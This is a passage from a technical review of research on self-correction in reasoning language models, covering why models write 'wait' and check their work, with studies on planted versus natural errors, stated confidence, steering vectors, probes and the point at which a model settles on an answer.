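Phan and colleagues then looked for the hidden ability in the activations. They used 1,000 GSM8K training questions to compare runs in which the model silently overcame a planted error with ordinary runs that were correct throughout. They averaged the activations over the words of the final answer in each group and subtracted the ordinary average from the planted-error average, much as Cheng and colleagues did to find their confidence direction. They call the result the critique vector. When they passed it through the output layer, the high-scoring words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "however" and "but" in the 32-billion-parameter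 DeepSeek model. This links whatever happens in a silent recovery to the words that open a check, even though the traces of the planted-error runs never acknowledged the error.

Adding the vector while a model checked someone else's solution raised the share of faulty steps it found by about five percentage points on one benchmark, ProcessBench. On the GSM8K questions with planted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On four standard benchmarks without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and most of the other models' gains were small.

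None of these results measures how often a burst begins, and one printed example suggests that the vector acts later, during the check. The 32-billion-parameter model had to find the error in a solution that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. With and without steering, it went through the steps, wrote "Wait" and went back over the sum. Without steering it again got 9 + 20 = 30, but with steering it got 29 and found the error.

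Jia and Mu had less success with steering. Their probes could predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an error, but steering along a single probe direction had no effect in 11,556 generations. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

### Stated confidence at the first mistake

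If a model notices its mistakes, one might expect its confidence to fall when it makes one. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, looked for this fall in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4. After every step, each model rated its confidence in that step and in the working so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution without seeing the ratings. In a blind check of 30 solutions, it picked the same step as a human in 28.

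The models' confidence hardly changed at the first error, where they rated the working so far at 95.1 to 99.9% on average. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of first errors in Llama and at most 1.6% in the other three models. Among steps at the same position, the ratings distinguished valid from invalid working with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, which is little or no better than guessing.

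Theron then cut each solution off just after the faulty step, replaced the model's ratings with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron also made the same edits after correct steps to measure how much damage unfounded doubt does.

| Model | Correct answers after a faulty step, rating 95% → 10% | Correct answers after a correct step, rating 95% → 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
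| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

So every model could repair some of its errors once there was doubt in the text, but the same doubt made it spoil correct work. In a second version, Theron also told the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever their rating fell below 50%. With the rating set to 10%, Llama went back after 92.3% of the faulty steps and 91.7% of the correct ones. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. Whether these models went back depended on the doubt and hardly at all on whether the step was wrong, which fits the low-confidence view better than this one.

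However, with the same instruction but the rating set to 95%, Llama went back after 49.1% of the faulty steps, compared with at most 4.5% of the correct ones. Something in the faulty working affected Llama even though the text expressed near certainty. It may have been the error itself or a contradiction that the error later caused.

Theron also calculates how often an alarm must be right for inserted doubt to help more than it hurts. If doubt adds g points after faulty steps and removes l points after correct ones, the break-even share is l / (g + l). For Llama without the extra instruction, it is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, and for the other three models it lies between 36 and 67%. Under the assumptions above, OLMo-3's "wait" would be right only 24% of the time. So many false alarms would hurt a reasoning model's results unless it usually kept correct work after checking it, and the low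 rate of changed answers suggests that it does.

That difference limits how far Theron's results apply here. All four models are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests but not to write long reasoning traces, and they had little training in checking a step without abandoning it. The percentage a model states may also not reflect all the information in its activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness*, models rated their confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones, yet the paper's probe could often distinguish the two.

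But that probe may not be detecting a particular mistake. In one 3-billion-parameter model, it predicted a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.79 from the first step alone, before any error had appeared in the text. This early signal can't be a reaction to the mistake, and more likely predicts that the attempt will go badly. The comparison of right and wrong traces on the same problem also did not show a difference in the one reasoning model tested, though only 14 problems were available. Four kinds of intervention barely improved accuracy or made it worse, but they were attempts to repair answers and did not test whether the signal makes a model go back.

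### Early mistakes and long continuations

Reasoning models can also continue long after a mistake without correcting it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined traces on competition problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The researchers split each trace into paragraphs, and Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked the paragraphs that introduced an error fatal to the answer. More than 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one paragraph was invalid.

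The model usually continued at length and coherently, drawing plausible conclusions from the wrong premise, a pattern the researchers call an "epistemic spiral". Failed traces had far more paragraphs than successful ones, so if the model could detect its mistakes, it had many chances to correct them.

However, this sample can't show how often the model notices its mistakes. By definition, a paragraph counted as invalid only if its error kept the model from the right answer, so the count leaves out every mistake that the model noticed and repaired. The sample does show that a model that has learned to check itself can still leave mistakes uncorrected.

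When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues restarted the model from the last valid paragraph, at least one new attempt reached the right answer in more than 20% of the failed traces. Token entropy also rose sharply at the paragraph where the failure began, which means the model was less certain about its next words there. But uncertainty while choosing a step is different from recognizing afterwards that the step was bad.

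A later study places the decisive moment much nearer the end of the trace. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted Qwen3 models from different points in their own failed traces. For many of these traces, the model could almost never solve the problem, even from the beginning. Others had a point of no return, after which at most about one in ten new continuations succeeded. The median position of this point was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

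The two results measure different things and need not conflict. A model may make its first serious mistake early but still be able to recover until late, if some continuations go back and fix the mistake. The models and problems also differ, so this is only one way to reconcile the results.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the point of no return from the activations. If the model represents which step went wrong, a probe should be able to identify that step. None of their single probes was more accurate than a rule that always picked a late step based only on the length of the trace. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task did no better than the rule in any of the ten runs. The average of several probes did slightly better than the rule under one training setup.

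This counts against the view, but not decisively. The labels were noisy because they came from only a few restarts at each point, and for about half the traces the probe's reading for the last step came from an earlier step. The expected signal also appeared weakly in the larger model, where a probe trained to predict whether the answer would be right gave a lower estimate at the failing step than at other steps in similar positions.

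### Planted mistakes and a model's own

The strongest evidence for the error-detection view so far comes from planted mistakes, and most of the evidence against it comes from natural ones. It is therefore important to know whether planted mistakes are easier to notice than natural ones.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models, of about a billion parameters each, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then gave each model unfinished solutions that ended either in a planted error or in an error made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

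Recognition was usually much lower on the second kind. It fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. It fell least for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors the model corrected still dropped from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of its failures, it wrote the same wrong result again.

The natural errors looked much like the planted ones. When Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 planted errors for each natural error in multiplication, 95 to 99% of the natural errors matched a planted one digit for digit. The two kinds differed in where they occurred. A planted carry error can occur in any sum, while a model makes its own carry errors in sums where it tends to get the carry wrong. If it then checks the sum by the same method, it is likely to get it wrong again.

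Phan and colleagues' results suggest that large reasoning models have some of the same trouble with their own mistakes, though they might be expected to do better than these models, which had learned to check from a fixed phrase and a narrow set of exercises. Without planted errors, the models they tested almost never recovered from a wrong conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter model had the best recovery rate of any model on either benchmark. It ended its thinking with a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K questions and answered only about one in nine of these correctly. With planted errors, such silent recoveries had made up more than half of all its GSM8K cases. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a natural mistake that lasts to the end of the thinking has already escaped every earlier check, and some of the questions were probably too hard for the model.

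Who appears to have written a mistake matters too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected it. When the same sentence opened its own reply, it simply stopped. Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

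If a model recovers from 20% of the errors in its own reply and 60% of those in the user's message, its blind spot is 67%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models could correct many of the errors when they appeared in the user's message, but did not correct them in their own text.

Natural mistakes were even harder to catch. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, so they missed most of these errors whether the errors appeared to be their own or the user's.

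Tsui added "Wait" after a planted error in the model's reply, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The model found the error after the word was supplied, whereas on the error-detection view it detects the error first and then writes the word. Kou and colleagues' test shows that this order does occur, since only the planted error could have made "wait" more common in their experiment. But an increase after planted errors doesn't show how large the increase would be after natural ones. If OLMo-3 wrote "wait" half as often after its own mistakes as after planted ones, the chance that a "wait" follows a real error would fall from 24% to about 14%, compared with 10% for a "wait" placed at random.

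## The view that the burst is a habit learned from training data

On the habit view, a model interrupts its reasoning to check because its training text contains checks at similar points, not because it is uncertain of its answer or has detected a mistake.

Suppose that in the training traces a check follows a share q of the answer sentences, and that nothing in the earlier text helps to predict which ones. If the model gives a check the probability p, its average prediction error at these points, called the training loss, is

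L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. If checks follow 60% of the answers in the traces, training pushes the model to start a check after 60% of its own answers, right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the habit even if most checks achieve nothing. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and a check repairs half of the wrong ones and never spoils a right one. Attempts then succeed 90% of the time with a check and 80% without one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to check all of them, although only one check in ten corrects an answer. Kou and colleagues similarly argue that because every token in a successful trace gets the same credit, training strengthens the link between "wait" and the check that follows it, not the link between an error and "wait". If checks don't improve the answers,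 or if they push responses past a length limit, the same process could remove the habit.

The habit view explains why many checks only confirm an answer, and why a trace's first word affects whether the model checks at all. If it is correct, a model that has never learned from text that contains self-checking should not start writing "Wait, let me check", even after reinforcement learning has made it much better at solving problems.

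### Where "wait" comes from

The habit is fairly easy to trace because it usually takes the same form. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's outputs for 17 reflective expressions and found that "wait" accounted for about 97% of the matches. The list left out "but", "hmm" and "actually", so "wait" must make up a smaller share of all revision markers.

Kou and colleagues counted the word in the outputs of 120 models, mainly on MATH-500 problems. They treated it as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. The table groups the models by training method.

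| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

(The table leaves out four models whose developers did not release the base model. All four write the word.)

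The 18 zero-RL runs raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of them "wait" stayed nearly absent. The models did not switch to another phrase. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" hardly ever opened a sentence by the end of training.

The clearest comparison is between models that share a base. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a zero-RL model built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Distill 32B, the same base fine-tuned on R1's traces, had about the same accuracy (89.5%) but wrote the word 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, nearly 2,000 times as often.

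OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, and these show that the word "wait" became common during mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses a more selective mix of data. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and rose to 4.03 during mid-training, when the data included reasoning traces. Its function also seems to have changed, since human experts judged 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from pretraining.

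Kou and colleagues suggest that models also pick up their particular marker words from the traces they are trained on. They point to OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a fine-tuned model that rarely writes "wait" but opens sentences with "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens and with "perhaps" 28 times.

### The exception and the limits

Only one zero-RL run, General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B-Base, produced the word "wait". The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." After the same training, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base wrote it only 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens.

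Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller base model had already learned the word, even though its outputs didn't show this. Alibaba raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data in one stage of Qwen3's pretraining, but it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. If it did not, reinforcement learning created the habit almost from scratch in this case.

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, already produced "Aha" and "wait". One response contains the line "Wait, I'm overthinking." Zero-RL training then made reflective words several times more frequent, which can make R1-Zero look like a second exception.

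It is harder to tell whether the habit came from training data in the case of a much larger model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model and reported that self-verification emerged without any human-written examples. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the base model on the shortest correct traces from the first round, after the model had cut passages it classified as redundant. Because the model generated these traces itself, they can't have introduced a habit from another model. But the base model may already have had the habit, and Kou and colleagues note that *Ring-Zero* doesn't report how often the base model wrote "wait".

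Kou and colleagues counted runs from models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly all of their evidence comes from mathematics in English. The comparisons between model families are observational, because the families differ in more than whether their training data contained "wait". The OLMo-3 checkpoints show at which training stage the model learned to write "wait", but not which documents it learned this from. A model can also check its work without writing "wait", so the word's absence doesn't prove that the model isn't checking.

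### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited habit

Once a model has the habit, reinforcement learning can change it a great deal. During OLMo-3's zero-RL training, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0, and the released model's rate was 12.4. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, whose base model also used the word, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

The increase depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, which lacked the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. After 400 steps, their model wrote "wait" 0.81 times as often as the base, while the released model wrote it 1.58 times as often. Both runs started from the same model, so an inherited habit can't by itself explain how strong the habit becomes.

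Some of the growth in the use of "wait" during training looks like repetition. Kou and colleagues compared three traces of OLMo-3 solving the same problem before, during and at the end of zero-RL training. The traces were roughly similar in length, but "wait" appeared 10 times in the first, 16 in the second and 36 in the third. Before training, the word introduced questions about a result, such as "Wait, is that correct?" By the end, it also introduced restatements of values that were already correct, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

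When sampling favoured the most probable tokens more strongly, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 13, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. Few of those uses can have introduced a separate check. But during the same training, "wait" also became a better indicator of whether a step was correct or contained a planted error, so the increase in its use can't all be empty repetition.

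Reinforcement learning can also erase the habit. Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly ever writes "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training might simply have favoured shorter responses. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. The rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01 among responses that finished within the limit.

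They had predicted that training would amplify the seeded word, and they leave open why it grew in OLMo-3 and disappeared here. The seeded word may not have helped the model solve problems. The 512 traces were short, correct solutions with few mistakes for a check to catch. A model that copied their style would have learned to write "Wait," without learning much about correcting itself, so writing the word would have done little to increase its reward during reinforcement learning.

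### Teaching the behaviour instead of the word

An earlier experiment introduced the behaviours directly, and reinforcement learning preserved them. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues, whose four-behaviour scheme several later studies adopted, studied why some models gain much more from reinforcement learning than others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

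In one study, two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it verified and backtracked more. Llama showed little verification or backtracking throughout. Before training, Qwen already showed more than Llama of all four behaviours the study measured.

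Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen combinations of the behaviours, always including backtracking. They fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, which they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

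Longer responses alone did not produce this gain. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% when the priming examples were just as long but contained placeholder tokens instead of reasoning. Examples with an empty chain of thought did no better, and Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours after training on them.

Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama only with examples that ended in wrong answers, and it improved just as much as it did with correct ones. This is strong evidence that a model can pick up checking and backtracking as patterns of text. Llama could not have learned from these examples that checking and backtracking lead to correct answers, so it must have learned that during the reinforcement learning that followed.

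After models were primed with examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. However, when the examples paired either subgoal setting or backward chaining with backtracking alone, that behaviour persisted. Whether reinforcement learning keeps a behaviour therefore depends partly on what else the model can do.

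To test whether ordinary training text could have the same effect as hand-made examples, Gandhi and colleagues used OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages. A language model searched 200,000 documents from this and a similar collection and found little verification or backtracking. The researchers then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from OpenWebMath documents that contained these behaviours and one from documents that mostly lacked them. The same model rewrote both sets in a question, thought and answer format. Llama matched Qwen's improvement after training on the first set followed by reinforcement learning, but improved little after training on the second.

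These results need not conflict with Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs, in which accuracy rose sharply without "wait", because Qwen often checked its work without using the word. During Countdown training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until one worked. Llama's results support the claim that earlier training supplies the checking behaviour, and Kou and colleagues' counts support the claim that it supplies the word. The evidence on the behaviour is narrower, since it comes mostly from one game and two small models, and in Countdown a model can check any candidate against the target immediately.

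### Separating a skill from its timing

To have a habit of checking, a model must be able to check and must do so at particular moments. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which of these training adds.

Venhoff and colleagues first identified each reasoning model's behaviours without a preset list. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence in a model's traces, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each average from a few features. Because they allowed it only 5 to 50 features in total, sentences with similar roles tended to activate the same feature. They had a language model describe what example sentences for each feature had in common. The final autoencoders used 5 to 15 features per model. When they retrained one autoencoder five times from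 different random starting points, about 93% of the features matched between runs.

Next, they looked for a way to produce each behaviour in the base model. They ran the reasoning model's traces through its base model and marked every position where the two would have produced different tokens. For each feature, they then optimised a steering vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

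Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the response while the reasoning model processes the same text. If both predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activations by picking the most active feature, and the program adds that feature's vector to the base model's activations. A second small network sets how much of the vector to add.

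The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives their MATH-500 results for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, along with the rates of "wait" from Kou and colleagues.

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
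|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (zero-RL) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | under 0.01 |
| Distill 32B (fine-tuned on traces) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B (fine-tuned on traces, then reinforcement learning) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 4.42 |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids of the four zero-RL models recovered about 76% of the gap on average while steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for models fine-tuned on traces. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely fine-tuned models average about 8%.

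For two of the zero-RL models, the researchers also replaced parts of the method with random choices. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks. Choosing a feature at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to 28% in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one. Both the type of steering and its timing therefore matter.

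Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while fine-tuning on traces changes the skills themselves. For bursts that open with "wait", their results fit better with a pattern that the model imported from its training traces than with a trigger that reinforcement learning tuned. The models that support the conclusion about timing almost never write "wait", and the method mostly fails for the models that do.

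That interpretation is uncertain because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, low recovery may also reflect the limits of the method. Recovery was higher for larger fine-tuned models, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the skills. Recovery also measures correct answers, so a hybrid could recover much of the gap without ever going back to check its answers.

The classifier doesn't show what triggers the burst either. It uses the reasoning model's activations to determine when and how to steer, but a feature that becomes active before a check could be responding to doubt, an error or a familiar phrase.

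### A signal that the base model does not act on

A fine-tuned model may have learned to check its work by attaching a new response to something its base model already represented. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) reports evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it on R1's traces.

Ward and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark where the reasoning model backtracked in a set of traces. They then ran the base model over the same text and recorded its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of these points, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the traces as a whole. The resulting direction captures how the base model's activations differ when backtracking is about to occur, before the model has processed the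 word that signals it.

Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The researchers also computed the direction from the fine-tuned model's own activations, and this second direction affected each model the same way the first had. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

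The direction does not work by promoting the word itself, since it did not favour "wait" or "but" when Ward and colleagues passed it through the output layer. Random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, but the direction had a much larger effect than noise or directions taken from deduction sentences.

So the base model already represents something that tends to precede a reversal, and fine-tuning on traces taught the model to respond to it. Ward and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum summary that they tested whether the direction represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. It might instead represent a mistake, or just a type of sentence that reversals tend to follow.

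The direction is only part of the trigger, whatever it represents. It was active through much of the text, often when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Steering with it worked only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that several such signals may act together. They studied only one pair of models and describe the result mainly as proof that such a signal can exist in a base model.

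### A learned habit can still have a trigger

Even if a model learned self-checking entirely by imitation, doubt or a mistake could still set off each check. A driver who learned from an instructor to look in the mirror before changing lanes still looks because they are about to change lanes.

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that nothing in the text helps to predict which answers a check will follow. If something does, the share q depends on the context x, and the loss is smallest when

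p(x) = q(x)

Suppose checks in the training traces follow 70% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. A model that gives every answer the same probability of a check can lower its loss by using any internal sign that an answer is wrong. Imitation can therefore train a model to respond to its own errors or doubts, as long as the checks in the traces tend to come where the model itself is wrong or in doubt.

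At least two models seem to have learned the habit from training data. The OLMo-3 base model acquired "wait" in mid-training, and before any reinforcement learning it wrote the word more than twice as often after a planted error as after correct working. Distill 32B learned its habit only from R1's traces, yet Cheng and colleagues could start or suppress its backtracking by changing its latent confidence. These results show that the learned habit can still respond to errors, confidence or both.

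The habit view is still distinctive in claiming that cues with no bearing on whether an answer is right can also start a check. One example is the effect of a trace's first word, and Kou and colleagues provide another. After zero-RL training, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 7 to 17 times per 1,000 tokens on mathematics benchmarks. It wrote the word only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens on science and engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the prompt contained five worked examples.

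The subject matter also differed, so the examples in the prompt may not be the whole cause. But DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on R1's traces, wrote "wait" 4.1 times per 1,000 tokens on the same questions with the same prompt, about as often as on mathematics. OLMo-3 is unlikely to have had almost no doubts or mistakes on these questions. More probably, it had learned to check itself when writing in one style, and the worked examples led it to write in another.

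## Whether "wait" marks a change of mind

If the style of a prompt can change how often a model writes "wait", the word may reveal little about what is going on inside the model. Readers of traces often take "wait" as the point where the model changes its mind, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's "aha moment". Other researchers argue that the model has often settled on its answer by then, and that the check after "wait" is unlikely to change it.

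Researchers test these readings by stopping a trace partway, making the model answer at once, and recording the answer and its probability. The model has changed its mind if the forced answer is 398 before a "wait" and 408 soon after, but not if it is 408 both times with much the same probability. This test, like a count of stated answers, avoids disputes over labels but misses changes of method.

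### Features active just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked instead at the activations just before "wait". They studied DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and its base model, the same pair that Ward and colleagues used. They trained a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but breaks down the activations of two models into one shared list of features. Each of its 32,768 features is a direction in activation space, and only a few are active at any one token.

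To measure how much feature j contributes to "wait", one could switch it off and see how far the word's probability falls:

m(j) = P(wait) − P(wait, with feature j set to zero)

If "wait" has a probability of 60% with the feature and 45% without it, the feature contributes 15 percentage points. A negative value means the feature made the word less likely.

Doing this for every feature would require running the model more than 32,000 times per passage, so Troitskii and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution instead. They calculated how steeply the probability of "wait" changes along the feature's direction and multiplied that slope by how active the feature was. For example, a slope of 5 points per unit and an activity of 2 give an estimated contribution of 10 points. The estimate is exact only if the probability changes at a constant rate. They averaged the estimates over 620 passages,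 each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the word's probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The features that make "wait" more likely mostly respond to "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracks. Adding one of these features strongly often made the model write only "wait wait wait", and subtracting it made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that many of these features simply promote the word, and could not tell whether they also trigger a particular kind of reasoning.

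The features that lower the probability of "wait" are more varied. To see what they do, Troitskii and colleagues steered the model on a single question, which asks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. The model had already found 2, 19 and 79. Without steering, it wrote "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations" and confirmed that one of the primes must be 2. With steering from just before that "Wait", the printed continuations show four patterns:

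- **Restarting:** the model proposes going back to its initial approach.
- **Doubting:** it repeats that it doesn't know which primes to find, or how many.
- **Concluding:** it wraps up and ends its thinking. When the same feature is subtracted, it looks for another possibility instead.
- **Recalling:** it drifts to unrelated matters, such as a study about the US government.

The features behind the first three patterns come from the list of those that lower the probability of "wait". A model can therefore have features for going back or voicing doubt that make the word less likely. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one question and very strong steering. The added vectors were at least as long as the activations, and some of the resulting text is a meaningless loop.

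Troitskii and colleagues then tested four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems on which the model had used "wait". It had solved 81 of them. Steering during the first 100 tokens with any of the three features that lower the probability of "wait" left accuracy at 79 to 84%. The fourth feature, from the other list, reduced it to 61%. All four features lengthened the median response, by 21 to 45%, so steering against "wait" did not make responses shorter. Some of that growth may come from the model recovering from the disruption.

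### Uses before and after the answer is settled

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, used forced answers to sort each "wait" by when it occurs. They cut traces off at successive points and computed the probability of the correct answer digit by digit:

P(408) = P(4) × P(0 after 4) × P(8 after 40)

If an answer's three digits have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, the whole answer has a probability of about 68%, the product of the three. In traces that reached the right answer, this probability tended to jump at one point instead of rising gradually. Hwang and colleagues called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

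Typical rethinks were "Wait, but actually" and "Wait, but in this case", while typical recalls were phrases that introduced a double-check. But Hwang and colleagues label by position alone, so they would count a "wait" before the jump as a rethink even if it introduced a check that confirmed a subtotal.

Distill 32B and s1.1-32B started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained Distill 32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000 traces. s1.1-32B produced about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink in Distill 32B was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the answer's probability. Two models can thus learn the same word from similar traces and differ greatly in how often such a rise follows it.

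Hwang and colleagues also found that the nearest "wait" on either side of the jump was usually close to it. This is weak evidence that the word causes the jump, since the nearest use of a common word will be close to almost any point in a trace. They describe their results as correlational.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the settling point more precisely in three other models. They forced an answer after every sentence and tracked when it settled on the model's own final answer, right or wrong. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence in its forced answer. If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually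 settled at one point.

Scalena and colleagues then counted how many sentences before and after the boundary had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. The rates were similar on both sides, and no word became more common in all three models or less common in all three. This suggests that a model writes "wait" about as often after settling on an answer as it did before.

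The share of a model's "waits" that come too late to mark a change of mind therefore depends on when the model settles. Google's Gemma 4 settled after only 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the benchmark. If it wrote "wait" at an even rate, 77 to 87% of its uses would come after that point. For gpt-oss-20b, which settled 43 to 68% of the way through, the figure would be 32 to 57%.

These figures leave out easy questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped any trace where the model could give the right answer without reasoning. In such a trace, every "wait" may come after the answer is settled.

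They also found many real changes of mind, in which a model held a different answer with high confidence before the boundary and later gave it up. They counted these in about 41% of the gpt-oss-20b traces they kept from MATH-500, and those traces were more than twice as long as the rest. Cheng and colleagues found a change of stated answer in only 11 to 16% of traces. The two studies used different models and selected traces differently, but part of the gap may arise because a model can favour an answer for a while without ever writing it down.

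Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 problems by up to 5 and made the model answer again.

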